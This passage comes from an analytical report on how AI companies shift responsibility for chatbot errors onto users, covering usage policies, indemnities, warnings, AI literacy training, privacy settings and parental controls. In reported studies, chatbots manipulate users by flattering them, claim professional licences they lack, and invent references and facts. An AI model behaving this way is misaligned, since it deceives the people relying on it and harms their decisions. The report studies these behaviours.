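A usage policy is a company's list of what users may not do with its AI. The fullest survey of these policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), is now out of date. Klyman read 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and found 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic had the most, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had the fewest, with six. All 30 developers banned illegal content. Twenty-six banned misinformation, but only 21 explicitly banned content that harms children, which Klyman took as a sign that some developers worried more about politics and reputation than about the severity of harm.

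He argued that these policies shift responsibility, and potentially liability, from developers to users who are often poorly placed to bear it. His best example is a rule against generating self-harm content. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to spread such content online, but much less for a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for help and breaks the rule by asking the wrong question. He also doubted that the policies would change how ordinary individuals behave, although he expected companies to comply for fear of legal trouble.

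Klyman's own evidence also supports a kinder reading. Developers use their lists as specifications for the product. OpenAI removed some prohibited material from GPT-4's training data and then trained the model to refuse certain requests, and Meta did similar work on Llama 2. In these cases the company shares the user's duty and carries out the larger part of it. The person in distress is safer if the model responds well to her, whatever the policy forbids. Well-meaning users can still learn the limits from the written rule, and it gives the company clear grounds for closing a scammer's account.

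To enforce its rules, a company has to see what people are doing, which reduces their privacy. Enforcement is also largely impossible when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Meta cannot watch people run Llama on their own computers, so compliance with its rules depends mostly on their goodwill and fear of the law. Meta can best prevent harm before it releases the model.

As in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic make their usage policies binding through their terms, which also add other prohibitions. Users of ChatGPT may not bypass its safety measures, and users of Claude may not rely on it to buy or sell securities. OpenAI also forbids individuals to use outputs about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on that person, including decisions about housing. If the letting clerk in the earlier example used her personal ChatGPT account to help decide who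 got the flat, she would break this rule. The rule is good for the applicant, but the terms do not commit OpenAI to making ChatGPT refuse the task.

Klyman complained that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies, which is now only partly true. OpenAI has published figures on enforcement in the European Union, and it lets users appeal if they think it has closed their account by mistake. However, Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers specified which violations would lead to a suspension and which to a permanent ban.

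### Who covers whose losses

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually including their legal costs. Suppose a man asks Claude for a short article about a local builder, and it invents a conviction for fraud. He publishes the article, and the builder sues Anthropic. The $100 cap doesn't bind her because she never accepted Anthropic's terms. But the man agreed in those terms to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to his use of the service. If a court enforced that clause, he could have to pay the company's legal costs as well as any damages.

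OpenAI's terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations, not from individuals, though the builder could still sue the man directly. Office Watch's *Six More Warnings Hidden in Copilot's Legal Fine Print* reports that Microsoft requires individuals to indemnify it for claims arising from their use of Copilot's output. Meta's licences for Llama contained a similar clause when Klyman examined them, and he thought it showed the shift of responsibility especially clearly.

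A consumer may have to pay on Anthropic's behalf if a copyright owner objects to something Claude wrote, but business customers can get protection from such claims. Anthropic promised that from January 2024 it would defend commercial customers against copyright claims over their authorised use of its services and pay any settlements it approved, according to an announcement quoted by the blogger Nils Durner.

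Bargaining power probably explains much of this difference. A large customer has lawyers who read the contract and can recommend another supplier, whereas a consumer clicks "accept". So developers can bear this kind of risk when customers can insist on it. But the promise Durner quotes covers only copyright, not factual mistakes. In a 2025 contract for business customers, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses outputs and for judging whether they are accurate.

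### Shared responsibility, vague accountability

Companies write more about their own duties in blog posts, research pages and policy essays. De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 of these documents in *What is Safety?*, with 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They chose these companies because their chatbots are widely used, and left out Microsoft because most of its documents addressed businesses. They used Google to search each company's website for the words "harm", "responsibility", "trust", "safety", "transparency", "accountability" and "mitigation", then took the top results, excluding duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. The final set had 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

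The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language presents people and establishes authority, and what a text leaves out. De drafted a list of codes for the content, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations", and refined it with Lima. Both then coded five more documents from each company, compared results and revised the list. They repeated this step before De coded the whole set. A second list covered rhetoric, including metaphors. Finally, the team compared patterns across documents and looked for assumptions and omissions.

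De and colleagues found that the companies presented safety as a job for almost everyone. The companies said that governments should write sensible rules, researchers and civil society should contribute, and users should follow the usage policies and report problems. Google also discussed the danger that people might trust an AI system too much. De and colleagues interpret this as extending responsibility to users, though it could equally be a reason for Google to design its products differently.

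The companies were much less specific about accountability for harm that AI has actually caused. Google, for example, promised to help shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation" but did not say who would face consequences after a harm. It also advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules and change the law only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly on AI, but wanted any regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

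The same documents also describe the companies' own safety work. OpenAI reported spending more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release. All three companies described testing, and the methods included "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic built filters against attempts to trick Claude into giving forbidden answers, and a system that detects coordinated misuse across many conversations. No user could do this work, and Google acknowledged that companies and developers are "at the frontline of defense from bad actors". OpenAI also pointed out that laboratory work cannot reveal every way people will abuse its products, which is a fair reason to ask users for help after release.

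The companies accept forward-looking responsibility, but their terms of use limit what they owe consumers when their precautions fail, usually to $100 or a few months' fees, unless the law requires more. De and colleagues focused on how companies talk about safety and did not analyse these clauses. Safety statements and terms of use together give a fuller picture, because a company can write at length about sharing responsibility and still limit its liability in the contract.

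The study's findings depend on judgement, and De and colleagues accept that they do not generalise. The findings cover three companies' public statements up to July 2025, not what happened inside the companies or how readers understood the documents. The researchers found these documents by searching for "responsibility", so the companies were bound to seem preoccupied with it. But the researchers also searched for "accountability", so it is more telling that they found so little about who would face consequences.

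### Do these messages change whom people blame?

If warnings protect a company's reputation, people who have seen them should blame it less. Studies so far have not tested this directly, but they show how people divide blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, on AI systems that make important decisions about people. Its "users" are those who deploy such a system, so they resemble the letting agency more than someone chatting with an AI at home.

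Participants blamed both developers and users heavily, which suggests that people can blame a user without blaming the company any less. Participants blamed developers more when a decision seemed unfair, whereas their blame for users depended more on how harmful the decision was.

In the first study, some participants also read the AI system's simple explanation of its decision. This did not change how much they blamed anyone unless the explanation revealed discrimination, for example by race or gender, in which case they blamed developers and users more. An explanation is different from a disclaimer, but the result suggests that a short statement from an AI system does not easily shift blame. Lima and colleagues nevertheless warn that powerful organisations might use explanations to make themselves seem less responsible.

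In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral chatbot answer, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot claimed a professional licence, 22 participants named the company, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supplied references that were probably invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In a scenario about excessive flattery, six blamed the user, including one who thought users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

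Some participants felt that disclaimers made the company's position less clear. One held both the model and the company responsible but said, "The disclaimer puts the company in a grey area." Shi and colleagues take such comments to mean that disclaimers can make responsibility seem blurred or weaker. The evidence is thin, because the researchers did not compare people who saw a disclaimer with people who didn't. The participants were also mostly young and judged short, hypothetical conversations.

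The study gives a stronger reason not to blame users. Only about half of the participants recognised some of the subtler tactics, such as flattery and needlessly long answers, even though the researchers had asked them to look for manipulation. One participant said of political bias that users can't really avoid it "if they don't even realize it's happening".

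## Whether warnings and AI literacy work

A user who follows the advice to check important information has to notice the warning, suspect the particular answer that is wrong, know how to verify it, find the time, and act on what she learns. If four in five people who reached each step completed it, about a third would complete all five.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, most of which had people use AI for a practical purpose, such as choosing a car or looking into a symptom. Nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on what the AI told them, but few directly measured whether people became suspicious or tried to check. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear which of these steps went wrong.

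### Noticing the warning

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) directly tested the notice under ChatGPT's chat box. In the study, 186 fourth-year medical students chose a diagnosis for each of three cases, all of which fitted two diagnoses. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their minds. Students randomly assigned to see the notice displayed prominently changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no notice.

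The title overstates the result a little. So few students changed their minds that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The students were also wary from the start, giving the AI's advice about half the weight that people typically give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial also could not show whether the warning helps people catch a real error.

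Making a warning more prominent may not help much either, although the evidence is thin. For *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a Californian school student surveyed 52 people, who rated short passages of advice with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner. Asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 3.26 for the banner and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. People evidently can't report reliably how a warning affects them, so researchers have to observe their behaviour instead.

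The notice under the chat box is still there, but medical warnings inside the answers have almost disappeared. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), 26.3% of models' answers to medical questions included a medical disclaimer in 2022, compared with 0.97% in 2025. For answers about medical images, such as chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, thinks dropping the disclaimers makes people worry less about bad advice and use the products more.

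The researchers who measured the decline want compulsory disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the case and the kind of question. Adapting the disclaimers matters more than making them compulsory. A standard sentence attached to every medical answer would be another general warning, and the trial with medical students gives little reason to expect much from those. A warning that appears when someone describes chest pain at least gives her information about her own question.

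### Suspecting the right answer

People sometimes question what chatbots tell them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 real exchanges with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity in which the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user disputed the answer or asked what it was based on. This figure is generous as a measure of checking because it includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which only ask the system that may have made the mistake. But it misses users who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so, because they are counted as having accepted it.

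Users were far more sceptical about some subjects than others. Among longer conversations, 14% of those that began with a request for technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason is that people soon find out when code doesn't run. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so their figures can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

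Doubting everything makes sense only when errors are common, as they still were in AI answers about news in 2025. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Maitra and colleagues quoted this figure as the share that misrepresented the news. The breakdown in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* is less dramatic, with serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%.

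These rates change quickly. The EBU and BBC report that, in the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37%. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

As answers improve, users need some sign of which ones to doubt. Developers could display how uncertain the model is, but it is hard to do this in a way that helps. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans with degrees eight hard medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of those answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answers. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The rest saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer,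 a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 66% without a display and 62% to 65% with one. In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

Two of the displays made things worse in some ways. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. When people saw a score for each step, they clicked on a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, perhaps because looking at the scores already felt like checking. The researchers suspect that the model's confidence was too often high when it was wrong, so a model with more accurate uncertainty estimates might produce better results.

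Expressing uncertainty in ordinary words may work better than giving scores. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. In the real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that users checked only slightly more when answers were hedged.

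Outside a chatbot, people may first have to realise that they are dealing with AI. *Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) cites research from 2020 in which people struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing, and models write far better now. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which labelling messages as AI-made did not reliably make them less persuasive. Knowing that AI wrote a message also doesn't tell the reader whether it is true. A cloned voice on the telephone has no label, and the listener has only seconds to decide. Calling the person back on a known number is a better defence than listening harder, because it works even if the copy is perfect.

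### Knowing how to verify it

Users who doubt an answer need sources to check it against. In the exchanges that Biswas and Lin studied, 31.9% of answers seemed to invoke research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. After correcting for false positives in detecting such language, they estimated that about 16 answers invoked an authority for every one that contained a web address. Some links may have been lost from the stored conversations, so users probably saw more sources than the records contain. The broadcasters also found serious sourcing problems in almost a third of the news answers.

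Even people who look things up can get the wrong answer. One of Villavicencio's participants reported checking the answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. Others realised that the AI had made a mistake when its links turned out to be broken.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked members of the public to use leading AI models to identify the condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Blanchard and colleagues report that these people did much worse than the models did on their own, and no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. The models often gave good and bad information together, and users struggled to tell which was which. A more accurate model would help, but by less than its test scores suggest if people still can't tell which of its suggestions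 to follow.

People are also more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A patient who cannot understand her test results is therefore more likely to accept a chatbot's mistaken reading of them than a doctor who could spot the mistake would be.

### Finding the time

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the answers are wrong. Take an office worker who uses an AI system under these assumptions:

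- She gets 20 answers a day that matter, for 250 days a year, which makes 5,000 answers.
- Each check takes three minutes. Villavicencio's participants spent 23.8 minutes on average on a session of eight questions, including instructions and questionnaires.
- A check catches half of the errors, since those participants rejected about half of the wrong answers.
- The error rate is 5%, 1% or 0.1%. These rates are invented.

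| Error rate | Wrong answers a year | Errors she misses even if she checks everything | Hours of checking for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 125 | 2 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 2 or 3 | 100 |

Checking everything takes 250 hours a year, or more than six working weeks, whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, this is worth doing if a typical error would lose her more than two hours of work. At 0.1%, an error would have to lose her more than 100 hours. Most office mistakes waste much less time than that, so it would be sensible for her to stop checking, and all five errors would then get through. If one of them is the wrong deadline for a lawsuit, she will regret not checking, but she could not have known which of the 5,000 answers to look at.

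When errors are rare, she probably catches fewer than the half assumed in the table, because someone who has checked hundreds of correct answers in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one. Whether checking is worthwhile also depends heavily on the type of work. A programmer with good automated tests can check an answer in seconds, so checking remains worthwhile at much lower error rates.

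With the same figures, if the developer cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, a worker who checks nothing ends up with 50 errors a year, while a worker who checked every answer from the old system would have missed 125. Under these assumptions, any improvement that more than halves the error rate prevents more errors than checking everything, and it takes none of the user's time. The developer also has many more errors to learn from than any one user does. If a million people each get 20 answers a day, an error rate of 0.1% produces 20,000 wrong answers daily, which is plenty to study and fix.

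### Acting on what the check shows

At the last step, people may follow bad advice or reject good advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without AI help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. But when a physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the physician switched only 64.3% of the time.

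Students can be even more reluctant to take advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT to help with a quiz. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, while in only 13 the student got it wrong by following an incorrect one.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with a bleaker result. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because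 12 errors in 40 is a high rate and the suggestions were made up, these figures are a poor guide to real hospitals. But they show that people who are good at a task can still defer to a machine that is wrong.

A warning that makes people trust all AI answers less would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Users need help telling good answers from bad ones, so researchers testing a warning should count it as a failure if people reject more of both.

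### Which warnings help

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, although they are among the easiest for an organisation to add. Cited sources and inconsistencies that users could see worked better, because both make answers easier to check. Explanations of an answer could backfire by making people more likely to rely on it, whether it was right or wrong.

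The most promising warnings described where a particular AI system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. No study in the review compared topics where errors are more likely or more serious with safer topics, so it is still unclear how much people adjust their checking to the topic without being prompted.

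The office worker's case shows why precision matters. Suppose the error rate is 1%, and the developer can flag a tenth of the answers as risky, with 80% of the errors among them. If she checks only the flagged answers, she spends 25 hours a year instead of 250 and catches 20 errors instead of 25. Each error caught now takes her an hour and a quarter of checking, down from ten hours. But only a developer or deployer that has measured where its system fails can write a warning like this, so the company has to do that work before the user can check selectively.

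### Teaching people to use AI

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. Training can cover much more than a one-line notice, and some of it works, at least for a short time.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why they go wrong, then practised judging and improving on a chatbot's answers. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. The researchers had made some of the suggested prompts too vague to produce a good answer. After using a vague prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. The workshop group was also better at judging whether answers were correct,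 and had modestly higher final scores.

The analysis included 116 pupils. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also did not teach pupils to verify facts against outside sources, which users would have to do to follow the instruction "check important info".

A lighter intervention failed with older students. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly chose some final-year high school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. According to a summary from the University of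 Warwick, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct advice, so it made them more doubtful of ChatGPT but no better at judging when it was wrong.

Teaching people which questions to avoid may be easier than teaching them to judge the answers. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, ran a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university degree. People who watched a short animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, such as whether their symptoms needed a doctor, at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 3.12 among people who saw no educational material. Their willingness to ask safer questions, such as what a condition is, did not change.

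A good warning should produce this kind of selective caution, but the trial measured what people intended to do, not what they did. Lessons like these also go out of date. The researchers based theirs on what ChatGPT could do in late 2023 and early 2024, and a rule against asking it to interpret a blood test may become too cautious as the models improve.

Fan and colleagues measured behaviour in 274 American adults, who either watched a video about the history of AI or played the part of a language model going through its training. Everyone then dealt with a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had done the role-play, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Among those who paid, the role-players gave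 more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking, which hints that they had become more discerning and not just less generous.

None of these trials shows that the gains last. Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session as the training. Clerc and colleagues waited only two days and called for longer studies. Until someone tests people again after several months, a government that pays for a single workshop risks paying for gains that soon fade.

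More training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors, either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. As NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so the training may still have helped somewhat.

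Knowing more about AI may even make people overconfident. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most.

### AI literacy as policy

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required companies that provide or deploy AI to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them (Interface, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, 2026).

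In 2026 the EU revised the article as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the Act. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to make the AI literacy requirement voluntary, while the European Parliament wanted more prescriptive wording. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the compromise was a binding "obligation of means", or a duty to make an effort. Under the new wording, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

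Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, interprets the revised article for companies in *AI literacy*. It says they don't have to use a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. They should take account of what their staff already know and how they use AI, and keep records of the training. It adds that a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, so the article still has some force.

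Article 4 puts a duty on institutions, and in that respect it is the opposite of responsibilization. If the letting agency from the earlier example operates in the EU, it has to help its clerk understand the chatbot. But the agency can comply by running a decent course without lowering her quota, which gives her knowledge but no extra time. The article also covers only staff and others who work with AI on an organisation's behalf. It does not require OpenAI to teach anything to people who use ChatGPT at home, or the agency to teach the applicant.

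Outside the workplace, AI companies fund some of the teaching. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI, with funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers need this training, and the companies know their products well. But the companies have an interest in lessons that present errors as something for pupils to manage, so schools should ask whether a course also covers what the companies could do about errors.

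Benhammou makes a case for expecting more of users, arguing that they share responsibility with developers for how well AI serves people. The part individual users control, she says, is whether ignorance leads them to accept what AI produces. Literacy can reduce that ignorance, but her argument also implies a limit to what literacy can achieve, because a user who knows that chatbots invent things still can't stop them from doing so.

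Some training would be worth having however good AI products became. The role-play that made people harder to persuade is one example, because criminals can run their own AI systems, and improving ChatGPT won't protect their victims. Users would also still need to learn what not to tell a chatbot and when to see a doctor instead, because only they can make those decisions. Training is much harder to defend when it takes the place of a fix the developer could make, as when a company runs classes on spotting invented references while its chatbot still presents them as real.

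In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, before and after training in how to write prompts. People's mistakes carried over into the assistant's answers, which made its advice worse and lowered the final scores. The researchers concluded that AI literacy and prompting skills may not be enough and called for changes to the systems.

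Developers can reduce chatbot errors with a small change. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 study in which researchers put false medical details into questions. Chatbots often repeated the details and explained conditions that don't exist. When the researchers added a one-line caution telling the model that the information might be inaccurate, GPT-4o's error rate fell from around 50% to less than 25%, according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. That is still far too high for medical advice, but a developer can add a line like this once for all users, and it works even if none of them reads it.

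## How much control consent and settings give users

Unlike a warning, a setting changes how the product behaves. Someone who turns off training on her conversations doesn't have to spot an error or find a second source. But she has to choose before she knows what she will tell the chatbot or what the company will do with it. Privacy lawyers studied this problem long before chatbots became popular, and much of their argument also applies to parental controls and the permission prompts in AI agents.

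### The case against privacy self-management

Privacy self-management means protecting privacy by giving people notice and choices and asking for their consent. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, named this approach in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012), which the *Harvard Law Review* published the following year. He accepts that privacy law needs it, but argues that lawmakers expect it to do "work beyond its capabilities".

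Some obstacles come from how people make decisions. Solove cites a survey in which only 4.5% of respondents said they always read websites' privacy notices. People also often misunderstand these notices. In another survey, 75% wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information with other companies. Someone who understands a notice may still lack the expertise to judge its consequences, and even an expert may choose differently depending on how a company presents the options. Shortening the notice helps only a little, because a version simple enough for most people leaves out consequences they need to know about.

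Solove also reports that people share more personal information when they feel in control, whether or not the control is real. More settings could therefore make some users less careful.

Solove finds the structural problems more troubling, since they would prevent even a rational, well-informed person from managing her privacy. She deals with too many organisations to keep track of what each does with her data, and some hold it without her knowing they exist. Solove compares her to a student whose five or six teachers each set a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which adds up to more than the student can finish.

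McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how long the reading would take an American internet user:

- The median privacy policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute.
- The average user visited about 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by 12 would count many sites repeatedly, so the researchers reduced the yearly totals to 66% and 74% of that. This gave 467 sites at work and 995 at home, or 1,462 altogether.
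- Reading 1,462 policies for ten minutes each takes 14,620 minutes, or 244 hours a year.

The plausible range was 181 to 304 hours. The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because only weekly and monthly figures were available and had to be extrapolated to a year. People also don't need to study the policy of every site they glance at. On the other hand, the estimate allows for just one reading of each policy and no time to compare rival sites, which users would have to do for competition to improve privacy. If the office worker in the earlier example read all these policies and checked every AI answer, she would spend nearly 500 hours a year, or about twelve working weeks.

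Even with unlimited time, people could not judge the risk of revealing a fact about themselves, because of a problem Solove calls aggregation. A person reveals one harmless fact today and another next year, and a company combines them to work out a third that she never disclosed. When she reveals the first fact, she does not know what she will reveal later or what methods companies will have for analysing what she has shared.

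The harm is also hard to assess in advance. The benefit of sharing information usually comes at once, while the harm may be small, delayed and spread across many companies. Solove compares privacy violations to bee stings, which are minor individually but can be lethal in the hundreds. People deciding for themselves also have little reason to consider the effects on society, which benefits, for example, when people can explore ideas unobserved and when medical research can use their data.

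### What chatbot users agree to

Reading time is a smaller problem for someone who uses only one or two chatbots. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, analysed 28 documents covering the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. Reading all of them would take under five hours at ten minutes each, but the reader would still miss important information because the companies left much of it out or described it vaguely. Amazon's privacy policy, for instance, did not mention AI training, though a notice in its chatbot did.

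All six companies appeared to train their models on users' conversations by default. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out, while Meta offered no clear way to do so. Anthropic had trained on conversations only with users' explicit permission, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on them unless users opted out. A user who had picked Claude for its earlier policy therefore had to decide again.

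Business customers generally got the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, did not train on an organisation's data unless the organisation opted in. So the companies could run a product without training on conversations by default, and they did so for customers with more bargaining power.

The table sets out what a user can decide about four features and what she can't yet know.

| Feature | Her choice | What she doesn't know when she chooses |
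|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Allow it or, at some companies, opt out | What she will say later, who will read it, and whether the company will change its terms |
| Memory of past conversations | Usually, leave it on or turn it off | Which details will affect a later answer |
| Connected accounts, such as email | Whether to connect them | What future messages will contain and which ones the AI will read |
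| Inferences from harmless details | Little, apart from saying less | What the details reveal in combination |

The training setting can also affect how long the company keeps a conversation. Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and for five years otherwise. Google kept conversations for 18 months by default, but it kept those that human reviewers had read for three years, separated from the user's account. Turning the setting off later may not undo the effects of earlier training, because conversations already used can continue to influence the model.

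Google told users, "Please don't enter confidential information in your conversations". This is prudent, since reviewers may read those conversations. But people consult chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and following the advice would make the product much less useful. Microsoft took on more of the work by promising to remove names, telephone numbers, addresses and other identifying details before training. This protects even people who have never opened the settings. But King and colleagues point out that the circumstances someone describes can reveal a great deal about them even without their name.

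Memory was on by default in ChatGPT and Copilot. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT could use memories when it searched the web through outside search providers. A detail someone mentioned while planning a holiday could therefore influence a search months later that she thought was unrelated.

Connecting an email account may give access to more than users expect, including future messages from people who never agreed to this. Some companies can use data from their own products without users connecting anything. Meta stated that it trained its AI on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not on private messages, and Microsoft used data from its Bing search engine and MSN.

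Chatbots also make aggregation easier, because people tell them so much in one place. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for alcohol-free drinks to serve at a party, then for ways to avoid feeling sick on the train, and a month later for two-bedroom flats near her mother. She hasn't mentioned a pregnancy, but the three requests together suggest one. She could turn off the chatbot's memory, but she would have to realise that a question about drinks was personal information.

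### Parental controls

Parental controls work the same way but also depend on a parent, who has to find out that the child uses a chatbot, locate the controls, link the accounts, choose the settings and review them when the product changes. When OpenAI launched parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, parents could set quiet hours, turn off memory and opt their teenager's conversations out of model training. The teenager had to agree to the link and could later undo it, although OpenAI would then notify the parent.

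Some of these decisions do belong to families, since only a parent knows when a particular 14-year-old should be asleep. But controls like these protect very few children if most families never set them up, and few families had done so on Snapchat. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 had linked their accounts to a parent's. That is about 2%, more than a year after Snap introduced the feature. Families may behave differently with chatbots, but a company would need to show much higher uptake before counting parental controls as its main protection for children.

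Linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a child's doesn't guarantee that the parental controls will work. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, tested the controls soon after their launch and got round them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. This was one person's test of an early version, and OpenAI may since have made the controls harder to avoid. But because they are attached to an account, a child can get round them by opening another one, and a parent can't prevent that from the settings page.

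Companies can also protect children without waiting for parents to act. According to King and colleagues, Microsoft said it did not train Copilot on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' conversations only if they opted in. OpenAI and Meta did not explain how they treated teenagers' data, and King and colleagues concluded that both probably trained on it by default. Microsoft's rule applied whether or not parents knew about the setting. One question in the lawsuits involving minors is how much else companies may leave to parents.

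### Approving what an agent does

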